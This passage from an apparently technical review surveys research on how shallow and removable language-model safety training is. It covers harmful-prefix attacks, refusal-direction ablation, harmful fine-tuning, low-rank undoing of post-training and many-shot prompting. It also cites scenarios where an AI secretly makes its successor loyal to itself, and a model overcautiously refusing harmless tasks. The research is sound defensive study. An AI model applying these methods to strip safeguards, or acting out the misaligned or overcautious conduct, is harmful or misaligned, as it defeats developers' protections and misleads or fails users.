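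They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on these examples, mixed with its own answers to harmless requests so that it would stay useful. Half the time the refusal came at the very start, and otherwise it followed 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. The training raised the divergence from the base model at later positions, so low divergence there is not inevitable. When an answer began with five tokens of harmful text, the share of harmful continuations was 2.8%, down from 42.1% before the training. With forty tokens, it was 4.5%, down from 57.0%. Two other kinds of attack also succeeded less often. On a general test of helpfulness, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

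Lyu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a control group. They trained one copy of the Llama chat model further on ordinary refusals. They gave another copy recovery training similar to that of Qi and colleagues, placing 50 tokens of harmful text before each refusal.

| Length of harmful text before the model continues | Ordinary refusal training | Recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 75.3% | 3.8% |
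| 50 tokens | 80.4% | 9.0% |
| 75 tokens | 81.6% | 13.2% |
| 100 tokens | 84.3% | 20.9% |

The percentages are the share of answers with no stock refusal phrase in the next 50 tokens. This measure is cruder than a judge's reading and counts nonsense as a failure to refuse, which may be why the figures for ordinary training are higher than Qi and colleagues' 57.0%. The columns can still be usefully compared. Training on more ordinary refusals left the model badly exposed, while recovery training helped a great deal, though less as the harmful text got longer.

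Recovery training also worked less well when the harmful text came later in an answer that had started as a refusal, with failure rates of 18.4% to 34.3%. Lyu and colleagues then tried a broader version, which finds the points in an answer where harmful text is most likely relative to refusal and trains the model to recover from them. This lowered those rates to 2.7% to 5.9%, but for answers that were harmful from the start, it did no better than the simpler training. They present it as a first attempt at a defence.

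Neither group made a chat model that stays safe when someone with its weights is determined to remove its safeguards. Qi and colleagues found that their deeper version lost less of its safety after harmless fine-tuning but was still vulnerable to training on harmful examples. If a developer also releases the base model, deeper training of the chat model does not change the base weights.

### Other methods, other patterns

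Recent work suggests that shallowness depends on the training method and is not a fixed property of post-training. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (September 2026), Nguyen, Dras and Naseem trained three base models in three ways on closely matched data. The first method was ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The second added written reasoning, before the answer, that explained why each request was safe or harmful. The third, odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), used pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

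The table gives two rates for each model. The first is the share of harmful prompts, many of them disguised, that got past the model's refusals. The second is the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts that it refused.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.5% / 6.0% | 72.1% / 0.4% | 33.3% / 17.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.3% / 59.6% | 31.0% / 36.0% | 7.4% / 62.4% |
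| Fine-tuning with reasoning | 6.7% / 42.8% | 7.9% / 0.8% | 4.3% / 24.0% |
| Preference pairs (ORPO) | 1.2% / 34.4% | 0.0% / 31.6% | 3.8% / 32.0% |

In the Llama and Qwen models, the signal that separates harmful from harmless requests peaked in the middle layers after supervised fine-tuning or ORPO, but built up gradually through the network after training with reasoning. The training method therefore changed how concentrated refusal was across the layers, even though all three methods trained the models to do much the same thing.

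This is weaker evidence against shallow alignment than it first appears. A model processes each token through successive layers, so a signal can be spread across many layers and still matter only for the first word of an answer. Nguyen and colleagues did not measure divergence along the answer. Models with a more spread-out signal were also not consistently safer, since fewer harmful prompts got past the Llama model trained with ORPO than past the one trained with reasoning.

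An October study, *SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), did measure positions. It had a model write a short assessment of what the user wanted, then a one-word decision to comply or refuse, and then its reply. Reinforcement learning rewarded correct decisions in long conversations where an attacker gradually approaches a harmful request. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average share of safe replies across five tests rose from 59.9% to 90.4%, but wrongful refusals on one test of harmless requests also rose, from 10.0% to 20.4%.

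When Ma and colleagues compared the model before and after this training, the divergence was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded during the reply. The curve had a different shape from Qi and colleagues', but in both cases a short stretch of text determines what follows. Removing the decision from the format weakened the defence more than any other change they tried, and on attacks written by people it left the model less safe than it had been with no defence. Forcing the decision to be a refusal made every reply safe, even before training. The effect of the safety training was still concentrated, but it had moved from the opening words to the decision.

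They also started from a Llama model that had already been through Meta's post-training, not from a base model in the sense used here, so their measurements show only what their own training added.

### Whether this holds for reasoning models

The best evidence for shallow alignment comes from 7-billion-parameter chat models released in 2023 and 2024. Qi and colleagues chose Llama 2 and Gemma because they thought that, of all open models, these had safety training closest to that of the leading closed models. Newer models show signs of the same pattern. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B also predicts refusals and harmful answers better after the first few tokens. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, the newer Llama and Gemma chat models still failed 29.0% and 22.6% of the time after 100 tokens of harmful text, even with recovery training. But no model in any of these experiments has more than 9 billion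 parameters.

Current reasoning models write at length before they answer, and this difference matters more than size because the choice to comply or refuse no longer has to be made in the first token of the output. Ma and colleagues' results suggest that the effect of safety training would then be concentrated where the reasoning reaches a decision. However, their models wrote only a brief assessment in a fixed format, and a long chain of reasoning might reach a decision gradually or reverse it.

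Shallowness arises partly because training has few bad beginnings to correct. Reinforcement learning on long reasoning could also weaken this cause, since a model that reasons for several pages has more chances to start down a harmful path, and training could reward it for turning back. But the model could equally learn to decide whether to refuse in its first sentence of reasoning, which would move the shortcut from the start of the answer to the start of the reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues left this kind of reinforcement learning out of their comparison, and Lyu and colleagues' theorem does not cover it.

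Outsiders would find this difficult to check, because per-token KL divergence requires the predictions of both the base model and the chat model, and developers of closed models seldom give detailed enough access to either. Even where both sets of weights are public, the measure is harder to interpret if the base model already refuses. The base version of Qwen3.5-9B, for instance, probably begins most answers to harmful requests the same way its chat version does. A low divergence over the opening words would then reflect the pretraining data, and would be weak evidence of how far into an answer the model's caution extends.

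## Where safety training sits in the weights

Even if most of a chat model's caution depends on the first few words of its answers, safety training may have altered much of the network. Divergence along an answer measures only the model's output, and a small change in output could come from slight adjustments to every weight or large adjustments to a few. To study the network itself, researchers have measured how small an alteration is enough to change its behaviour and looked for the internal activity and weights that refusals depend on.

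### Low-rank updates

Most of a language model's weights form large grids of numbers called matrices. A layer of the network multiplies a list of input numbers by a matrix to produce another list, which goes on to the next step. Ordinary fine-tuning can adjust every number in every matrix. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving the original matrix $W_0$ alone and training a correction to it, which is the product of two much thinner matrices:

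$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

In the smallest case, $B$ is a single column and $A$ a single row:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\\3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0&1\\4&0&2\\6&0&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

Six numbers determine all nine entries of the correction. Every row is a multiple of the same row, so the matrix has rank 1. Adding a second column to $B$ and a second row to $A$ allows a correction of rank 2, which can combine two independent patterns. A low-rank update is a correction whose rank is small compared with the size of the matrix.

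The saving is much greater in a real model. As *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) explains, an update of rank $r$ to a matrix with $n_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $n_{\text{out}}$ outputs has $r(n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}})$ trained parameters. A matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16,777,216 weights. A rank-8 update to it has

$$8 \times (4{,}096 + 4{,}096) = 65{,}536$$

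parameters, or 0.39% as many. Once someone adds the correction to the original matrix, however, all 16.8 million weights may have changed. The update has few adjustable numbers, but it isn't confined to a small area of the network.

Hu and colleagues found that an update of rank one or two could be enough to adapt GPT-3 to a new task, even in matrices with a full rank of 12,288, and that the trained parameters could be as little as 0.01% of the model. This low-rank training often worked as well as full fine-tuning. DeBERTa XXL, a language-understanding model with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged 91.3 on eight standard tests after low-rank training of 4.7 million parameters and 91.1 after full fine-tuning.

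None of these tasks, which included summarising conversations and turning questions into database queries, involved safety. Since a low-rank update can change how a model summarises, it is weak evidence that safety in particular takes up little of the network if such an update can also change whether a model refuses. The pretrained model could already do most of what each of these tasks required.

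### gpt-oss-20b-base

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists pretraining and "Post-Training for Reasoning and Tool Use" as separate stages, but OpenAI published only the post-trained versions. Within two weeks, Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta, released gpt-oss-20b-base, an altered version of the smaller model that behaves much like a base model.

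According to VentureBeat (2025), Morris first tried to restore the model's pretrained behaviour with prompts, which did not work. He then reasoned that a very small update might be enough if the model still contained most of what it had learned in pretraining. He trained a low-rank update of about 60 million parameters, or 0.3% of the model's 21 billion. The altered model no longer reasons step by step by default. It writes a wider range of text and answers some requests that OpenAI's version would refuse.

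It also reproduced passages from three of the six books Morris tried. His small update is unlikely to have taught it those passages, so they were probably already in the weights. This fits the view that post-training changes which speaker a model imitates much more than what it has learned.

Morris told critics that he had recovered the base model's distribution "with some error", and not its weights. The distribution is the set of probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens, and different weights can produce the same one. For instance, a network that multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3 gives the same result as one that multiplies by 1 and then by 6. His update could therefore have uncovered the old text predictor or built a new one from the same knowledge. Outsiders can't measure his error because OpenAI has not published the original base model.

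The altered model kept traces of the Assistant. It can still do reasoning tasks in OpenAI's own chat format, though less well than before, and a model that had never been through post-training would have had little reason to learn that format. It also sometimes answers as a polite chatbot when a prompt looks like a dialogue between a human and an assistant, but this is weaker evidence because base models without any post-training do the same.

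The 0.3% figure measures how much adjustment was enough to change the behaviour back, not how much of the network OpenAI's post-training changed. OpenAI may have altered every weight, even if a small adjustment could reverse the effect. Morris's tests were brief, and VentureBeat gives no harmfulness rate for the altered model, so the model is hard to compare with the base models in earlier sections.

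### One direction in the activations

Another way to look for safety training is to examine what happens inside a chat model when it refuses. As a network processes a token, each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A direction in the activations is a fixed set of multipliers, one for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its multiplier and adding the results gives a score. For example, with two activations and multipliers of 0.6 and 0.8, activations of 3 and 1 would score 2.6, while activations of −1 and 0.5 would score −0.2.

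*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* examined 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found in each a single direction in the activations that largely controls refusals. Some base models share this direction. Suppressing it made the chat models stop refusing most harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones too. With the direction strengthened, Google's Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

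Suppressing the signal did little damage to the models' other abilities. Llama 3 70B scored 79.8 on a broad test of knowledge, down from 79.9. Scores on TruthfulQA fell slightly for all the models, by 2.3 points for Llama 3 70B. Some of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, topics that call for caution.

One direction did not account for every refusal, however. With the direction removed, the 70B Llama 2 chat model complied with 62.9% of a standard set of harmful requests. Adding the model's default system prompt, which includes explicit safety guidelines, lowered that to 4.4%. For the largest Qwen model, a default prompt made almost no difference. Llama 2 apparently had another way to reach a refusal, which a written description of a cautious assistant could trigger. Arditi and colleagues found some evidence that the wording of the two prompts does not fully explain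 the difference between the models.

They describe their result as an existence proof and warn that it may not hold for larger models. They are also unsure what the direction represents, since it could stand for harm or danger instead of refusal. Later work has partly separated these ideas. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which one direction tracked whether a request was harmful and another tracked whether the model would refuse. Some attacks suppressed the refusal, but the model's activations still marked the request as harmful. *Minionese* also cites Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can each control refusal.

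*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a distinct direction for each. Refusals based on safety or content policy were more like one another than like refusals made because the model lacked an ability or the request was unclear. This may help explain the behavior of LLaMA 1, which often refused by claiming to lack the ability, and whose base and chat models seemed to refuse in partly different ways.

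Yet strengthening any of the different directions had much the same effect, making the model refuse more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. The researchers attribute this to a core that all kinds of refusal share, plus features that affect how the model words a particular kind. On this account, Arditi and colleagues had found an important part of how a model refuses, but not all of it.

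A July 2026 study of 24 open models found that refusal was spread over several dimensions and many layers, most widely in models with around a trillion parameters.

### Safety-critical weights

Many layers can contribute to the score along a single direction in the activations, so finding the direction does not show which weights matter. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for weights that Llama 2's chat models need for refusing but not for ordinary tasks. They found that these make up about 3% of the model, or about 2.5% by a second measure based on rank.

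Without these weights, the 7B model went from refusing every harmful request to failing to refuse over 90% of them. Its average accuracy on six general tests was originally 0.58 and stayed above 0.5. Wei and colleagues suggest that the small size of this safety-critical region may help explain why further training undoes refusals so easily.

The 3% figure leaves out most of what the model uses to refuse. To turn down a request for the steps of a fraud, a model has to identify it as a request for instructions, recognise that fraud is a crime, and write a sensible reply. Those abilities are useful for many other tasks, so Wei and colleagues excluded the weights behind them. When they removed the one rank out of 4,096 that was most important for refusing, without that exclusion, accuracy on the general tests fell from 0.58 to 0.38.

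Information about harm is also widespread in the network. The 7B model has 1,024 attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens. A simple classifier could distinguish harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy using the activations of a single head, and this worked for more than half of the heads. But removing the heads that did best on this test was less effective at weakening refusals than removing the 3%. The model seems to use fewer parts to turn information about harm into a refusal than to detect harm.

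If a small set of weights held all of a model's safety, a developer could protect it by keeping those weights fixed during later training. Wei and colleagues tried this and found that the protection almost disappeared as training continued. After very little training on harmless examples, the model failed to refuse 53% of harmful requests with no weights fixed and 23% with about two thirds of all weights fixed. After more training, the rates were 94% and 89%. Wei and colleagues suggest that the training creates new routes around the old safety mechanism, though they did not trace any.

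They tested only the 7B and 13B Llama 2 chat models, because few other models with public weights had strong safety training at the time. Later studies report quite different figures. Nguyen and colleagues cite one that attributes safety in Llama models to 50 attention heads and another in which 5% of neurons accounted for over 90% of the effect. A third found that a single neuron was enough to determine whether safeguards held. These figures can't all measure the same thing, since each depends on which components the researchers counted and how much damage to other abilities they allowed.

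Where safety training sits also depends on how the developer trained the model. Nguyen and colleagues found that each of their three training methods produced a refusal direction different from the base model's and from those of the other two methods. The directions from ordinary fine-tuning and preference training were closer to each other than either was to the direction from training with written reasoning. In Llama-3.1-8B, one attention head had the largest effect after ordinary fine-tuning, while a different kind of component did after training with reasoning. A single map of where safety training sits would therefore be wrong for many models, even those with the same pretrained weights.

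### The Assistant Axis

Refusal is one of the Assistant's habits, and the character as a whole also has a recognisable place in the activations. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three chat models with 27 to 70 billion parameters play 275 roles, such as an editor, a jester or a ghost, while answering the same 240 questions. They recorded the average activations for each role and looked for the main dimension along which they differed. In all three models, consultants, reviewers and similar professionals were at one end, and bards, ghosts and other theatrical figures were at the other. The ordinary Assistant was very near the professional end.

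The Assistant Axis is the difference between a model's average activations as the Assistant and those in other roles. To test whether this axis existed before post-training, researchers gave the base version of Gemma 2 27B the text that its chat version had written in each role. The main directions in the base model's activations were nearly identical to the chat model's. Because the chat model wrote the text, this shows that the base model tells these characters apart when reading them, but not that it would write them the same way.

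In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues took the axis from a chat model, strengthened it in the matching base model, and had the base model complete openings such as "My job is to". In the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, the completions more often described therapists, consultants and other helpful people, and mentioned religious or spiritual purposes less often. When the models described themselves, they more often used words such as "friendly" and "kind".

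Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mainly comes from helpful human characters learned in pretraining, and that post-training adds further associations, including the idea of being an AI. Anthropic likewise suggests in its summary of the study that the Assistant may inherit properties from such characters. The result supports the claim in the persona selection model that post-training refines an existing character. It is also compatible with persona neutrality, because a base model can represent the difference between a consultant and a ghost without favoring either one.

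The axis also affects safety. The three chat models gave harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time when asked harmful questions directly, and 65.3% to 88.5% of the time when a prompt first assigned them a character likely to comply. Pushing the activations towards the Assistant's end lowered that second rate considerably. Refusals rose only slightly in some models, and most of the improvement came from harmless answers to the same questions. Much of a chat model's safety may come from the Assistant character's general manner, which counting refusals would not measure.

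An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant on the axis, but the demon gives harmful answers more often. Across many roles in Qwen 3 32B, distance from the Assistant correlated only moderately with the rate of harmful answers. All three models also moved away from the Assistant during simulated conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI, without any attempt to make them do so. Conversations about coding and writing kept them close to the Assistant.

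Lu and colleagues describe the models as only loosely tethered to the Assistant persona. Limiting how far the activations could move from their normal range reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% in two of the models, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. This is a promising safeguard for a company that runs the model itself, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out.

### Three senses of "thin"

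Given these results, safety training could be called thin in at least three senses. It might change only a few tokens of the output, as Qi and colleagues found. It might depend on few parameters, as Wei and colleagues found for the part of the network needed only for refusing. Or it might be easy to undo, requiring little data, computing or skill. Six steps of harmful fine-tuning were enough to undo it in Llama-2-7B-Chat, and Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost of removing refusals from a 70-billion-parameter model at under $5.

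Full fine-tuning can adjust every weight in a network even if the only visible result is a new opening phrase. Training far fewer parameters can change a model's writing throughout a text, as happened when Morris trained 0.3% as many parameters as the model contains.

A change that affects only a few tokens can still be hard to undo. Qi and colleagues' limits on the first five tokens made the Llama chat model's refusals hard to remove as long as the developer controlled the training, although the model's safety still depended heavily on the opening words of its answers. Their recovery training extended the model's safe behavior well into an answer but left it vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning.

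The number of weights that training changes is also a poor guide to how hard the change is to undo. If a developer erased a fact by overwriting the few weights that stored it, someone who did not know the fact could not restore it from the altered model. By contrast, Wei and colleagues could still easily undo a model's refusals when two thirds of its weights were frozen. And if the developer has also published the base model, a user can avoid the effects of post-training by downloading that version, however many weights or tokens the training changed.

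A small change can also have large effects. In the conjuring example, the guarded professional started with odds of 9 to 1 over the writer of beginners' manuals, and the model explained the trick 11% of the time. Suppose that one score inside the network set those odds. Raising it by about 4.4 in favour of the manual writer would reverse them, and the chance of an explanation would rise to

$$0.1 \times 0.02 + 0.9 \times 0.95 = 0.857,$$

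or about 86%. Real networks have no such score for each author, but the calculation shows why the size of an alteration is a bad measure of its consequences. Most of the work of explaining the trick was done in pretraining, and the new score only makes it more likely that the model will use what it learned.

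## Safeguards built in during pretraining

A base model is released without post-training, so any safeguard in its weights has to come from pretraining, mostly from the choice of text. A developer can leave out text that teaches dangerous knowledge, so that no persona can explain a harmful procedure correctly. In the mixture formula, this changes what each persona is able to write. A developer can also choose text that makes harmful personas less likely to appear, which lowers their initial weights in the mixture.

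### What the odds predict

In the conjuring example, the writer of beginners' manuals started with a probability of 0.1. If a developer removes enough manuals from the corpus to reduce this to 0.001, the starting odds are 1 to 999 instead of 1 to 9, or 111 times lower. Each worked example in the prompt still multiplies the odds by ten, so about two more examples offset the reduction.

| Examples in the prompt | Chance of an explanation, willing author starting at 0.1 | Chance of an explanation, willing author starting at 0.001 |
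|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 2% |
| 1 | 51% | 3% |
| 2 | 87% | 10% |
| 3 | 94% | 49% |
| 4 | 95% | 87% |
| 5 | 95% | 94% |

The filtered model looks much safer on bare questions, with a rate of 2%, but the two models are almost the same after five examples. If further examples lose value quickly, as in the earlier illustration with $\alpha = 0.5$, the gap is wider. The filtered model then needs about fourteen examples, still a short prompt, to match the unfiltered one after three.

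Suppose the developer instead removes the knowledge by deleting every description of the trick. Even the manual writer then explains it correctly only 1% of the time, and the professional does no better. A weighted average cannot be higher than its largest component, so shifting weight between the two authors cannot raise the chance of a correct explanation above 1%. The formula therefore predicts that context will override a changed starting point but will not make up for missing knowledge unless it contains that knowledge.

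### Filtering out a branch of biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to train base models that had never learned the specialist biology most relevant to biological weapons. They worked with "proxy" knowledge, facts close to the dangerous subject but fairly harmless in themselves.

Their filter had two stages. In the first, a chat model read 15,231 papers that experts had marked as proxy material and picked out technical terms that are rare in general writing, which were then pruned to a list of 6,178. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the corpus. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on nearly 200,000 labelled documents checked whether the rest contained proxy knowledge. This stage was needed because, in one check, the word list caught 98% of the proxy documents but over half of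 the documents it flagged were not proxy material. Both stages together added less than 1% to the computation used in training.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, with no post-training. The last 50 billion tokens came from a richer mixture that included scientific papers and instruction data. One model was trained on unfiltered data. A "strong" filter discarded every document the word list flagged, 8% to 9% of the total. A "weak" filter did the same for most of training but used the classifier on the final mixture, where it discarded 5% of documents.

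O'Brien and colleagues tested them on WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-way multiple-choice questions written by experts. The test was easy to exploit. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, and three other language models correctly answered 405 of the 1,273 items without seeing the question. The researchers dropped those 405 and also made a harder version in which the model assigns a probability to each answer without seeing the options together.

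| Training text | Proxy biology, multiple choice | Proxy biology, options not shown | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

With the answer options hidden, the filtered models scored about 25%, the level expected from guessing. On multiple choice, they kept roughly half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance, perhaps because good test technique still helps on some questions.

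Filtering caused little detectable loss of general ability. The strong filter lowered the average test score by half a point, and the weak filter raised it, mostly because of one test of predicting the last word of a passage. O'Brien and colleagues caution that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests miss.

The unfiltered model had not learned much of this biology. The chat version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.6% on the same multiple-choice questions, over 20 points higher. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can prevent a model from learning a modest amount of specialist knowledge. It is an open question whether filtering would work as well in a much stronger model, which might reconstruct missing facts from related ones.

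### Ten thousand steps of retraining

To test resistance to tampering, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the proxy papers themselves, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with post-training defences. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text did not restore the missing biology knowledge, although it quickly undid the main post-training defence.

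Llama-2-7B-Chat already had the knowledge, so the six steps that undid its refusals only needed to change which character answered. By contrast, the attack on the filtered models had to teach them the subject.

Ten thousand steps is still not much training. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They expect the limiting factor to be good data. WMDP's creators spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and material about dangerous work would presumably be harder to assemble than harmless proxies. It is not known how much of this material an attacker would need.

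The researchers also tried to strengthen the filter by adding false biology to the training text. They had a chat model rewrite the papers with wrong facts, some subtle and some absurd. The false text gave no convincing improvement and often raised scores on the proxy tests, possibly because it exposed the models to the vocabulary.

O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 more questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, designed to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt, so filtering offers little protection once someone connects the model to a search tool that can supply the facts it never learned.

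Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes a chosen subject, did prevent the models from using the supplied abstracts. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues argue that this matters less than it may seem, because a person who can find the right passage can read it without the model's help. Their argument is persuasive when the user needs a single fact, but weaker when the information is scattered across papers that the user could find but not put together.

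### Giving harmful ideas a careful speaker

*Safety Pretraining*, published four months before *Deep Ignorance*, dealt with harmful and toxic text in general. It removed some documents, labelled others as harmful and rewrote others in a safer form. One of its rewriting instructions turns a passage into a conversation between a parent and a middle-school-aged child. The conversation must cover all the original ideas, the parent must immediately explain why any troubling idea is sensitive, and every sentence must be safe when read on its own.

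This changes little except the persona. The corpus still covers the subject, but the speaker is now patient and responsible. A model trained on enough such text should be more likely to continue a disturbing topic in a parent's voice.

The resulting model, SafeLM, has 1.7 billion parameters. *Beyond Safe Data* found that the post-trained version almost never complied with direct harmful requests, but complied with over 75% of them after fine-tuning on harmful examples. The rate stayed above 60% even with a word-selection procedure that SafeLM's developers had designed for use with the harmfulness labels.

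SafeLM was also overcautious. It refused to write an itinerary for a trip to Japan in Shakespearean style, partly on the grounds that this was culturally inappropriate, and it refused to help advertise nappies. Researchers promoting a rival method ran these tests, which cannot separate the effects of SafeLM's pretraining and post-training. Still, the tests suggest that careful pretraining text had not made the harmful personas hard to bring back.

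### Stories about well-behaved AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) focused on one persona, the AI system. The web contains many novels, news stories and research papers about machines that deceive people or seize power, and a base model may draw on them when it writes an AI's lines. The researchers therefore varied how much of this material they included in their models' pretraining data.

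One study compared four base models with 6.9 billion parameters. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, which made up about 1% of training. One model's documents showed AI systems behaving badly in difficult situations, while the other's showed AI systems that often considered behaving badly but then chose to behave well.

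The test had 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can either make it faithful to the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the base model chose the misaligned action, the one that put the AI's own ends first.

| Pretraining text | Scenarios that the added documents covered | Scenarios that they did not cover |
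|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The second column is the better evidence, because the researchers had generated thousands of training documents about situations similar to each scenario in the first. The fall from 40% to 6% on unseen scenarios shows that the models learned something more general about how an AI behaves. Adding good examples also worked much better than removing discussion of AI.

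All four models then had the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on documents about good behaviour. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of base training was nearly as effective, with a rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% when they were present throughout. The documents lowered the average score on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

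It is less clear why, after post-training, the model trained on text about bad behaviour did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may correct a behaviour more easily once a model has a clear representation of it. They trained each model only once, so small differences could be partly due to chance. The scenarios are also simple choices between two written options, which is very different from an AI acting over many steps.

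Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found a much less durable effect. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 artificial documents that linked AI systems with compassion towards animals. The model scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, against 40% after training on questions and answers with similar content. The advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training. The documents came to around 5 million tokens, a hundredth of what Tice and colleagues used even in their late version, so quantity may explain the difference in durability.

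For misuse, the more serious limitation is that the added documents target the AI persona, changing what an AI character does with its own power. They do not make fraudulent letters rarer in the corpus or less skillfully written. A prompt that starts in the middle of a begging letter involves no AI character, and these experiments give no reason to think the model would complete the letter differently.

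### Training a model to interrupt itself

*Beyond Safe Data* (June 2026) adds safety labels to the pretraining corpus. Software splits each document into passages of up to about 100 words, and a small classifier inserts a label after each one, marking it as safe or as unsafe in a specified way. The document ends after an unsafe label. A model trained on this text learns to label its own output as it writes and to stop after an unsafe label.

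The researchers pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and tested them on the harmful openings from *Safety Pretraining*. The ordinary base model produced harmful completions 9.89% of the time. The rate was 2.92% for the version trained with verdicts, and 1.01% for the version trained with both verdicts and short notes on how each stretch of text connected to the next. Nobody has reported how either version behaves after a prompt full of examples of compliance.

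In persona terms, this adds a second speaker to every document. The fraudster can still begin the letter, but an editor checks the text at regular intervals and may end it. This differs from making the fraudster less likely to appear. One advantage is that the editor can object late in a text, where ordinary safety training has little effect.

The habit depends heavily on later training. *Beyond Safe Data* put models through post-training, then gave them the first 20 characters of a harmful answer and measured how often they continued it.

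| Where the model learned to write verdicts | Harmful continuations |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 64.2% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% |
| Both | 7.5% |

Verdicts in pretraining alone gave no protection in this test. Combined with matching post-training, they more than halved the remaining failures.

That is useful to a company that controls its own model, but much less so for open weights. When the company also controlled further fine-tuning, mixed in a few of its own examples and adjusted the prompt format, the model complied with 7.0% of harmful requests after harmful fine-tuning. Without those two measures, which nobody can impose on a person who has downloaded the weights, the rate was 79.5%. Even harmless fine-tuning raised the rate from zero to about 21%.

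### Whether the measurements fit the prediction

O'Brien and colleagues put sixteen worked questions and answers before each test question, the kind of context that gets a model to answer when it would otherwise refuse. The filtered models still did poorly, especially when the answer options were hidden. Supplying the abstract restored performance immediately because it contained the missing fact, which the examples could not replace.

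The evidence about personas is thinner, because no one has taken a base model with a lowered starting point and counted how many examples cancel the change. In the closest test, O'Brien and colleagues compared two models from the *Safety Pretraining* project, one trained on filtered text and the other on unfiltered text. As they expected, filtering was a poor defence against a willingness to comply. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning, and examples of compliance in the prompt broke its safeguards more often than the unfiltered model's.

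This confirms that the safeguard yields to context, but it conflicts with the formula, which predicts that a user will need more examples, not fewer, when the willing author's odds are lowered. One possible explanation is that filtering also weakened the guarded author, since a model that has seen little harmful text may be worse at recognising a harmful request. *Safety Pretraining* and other work had already suggested that models need some exposure to harmful behaviour to avoid it. However, both models in the test were small and had been through instruction training, so the result is only indirect evidence about base models.

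Verdicts taught only in pretraining failed after a 20-character opening, which points the same way. The complication is similar, since ordinary post-training came between pretraining and the attack and may have already erased the habit of giving verdicts.

A single example in the context would more or less offset any of these safeguards, since one example multiplies the odds by ten in the conjuring table. In scenarios that the added documents did not cover, the rate of the bad choice fell from 40% to 6%, which divides its odds by about ten. The verdicts divided the odds of a harmful completion by just under four in one version and by about eleven in the other.

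Real examples are weaker than that. In Choi and Li's persona experiment, the three best examples multiplied the odds by about four. At that rate, multiplying the odds by ten takes at least five examples. The comparison mixes models and tasks, and the rates are averages, so a safeguard may be much stronger on some prompts. Still, a user could easily fit five or even fifty short examples into a prompt, so the gains from these safeguards look small compared with what a determined person can do by adding context.

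### Rare facts and common skills

As a general explanation, O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that precise knowledge, such as a scientific fact, comes from a small part of the corpus, which a developer can find and remove. They suggest that a propensity, such as toxicity or a readiness to comply, needs no precise information and can emerge from almost any part of the corpus. Their examples do not include fraud or propaganda, but both seem to be mainly matters of propensity, as do most kinds of abuse.

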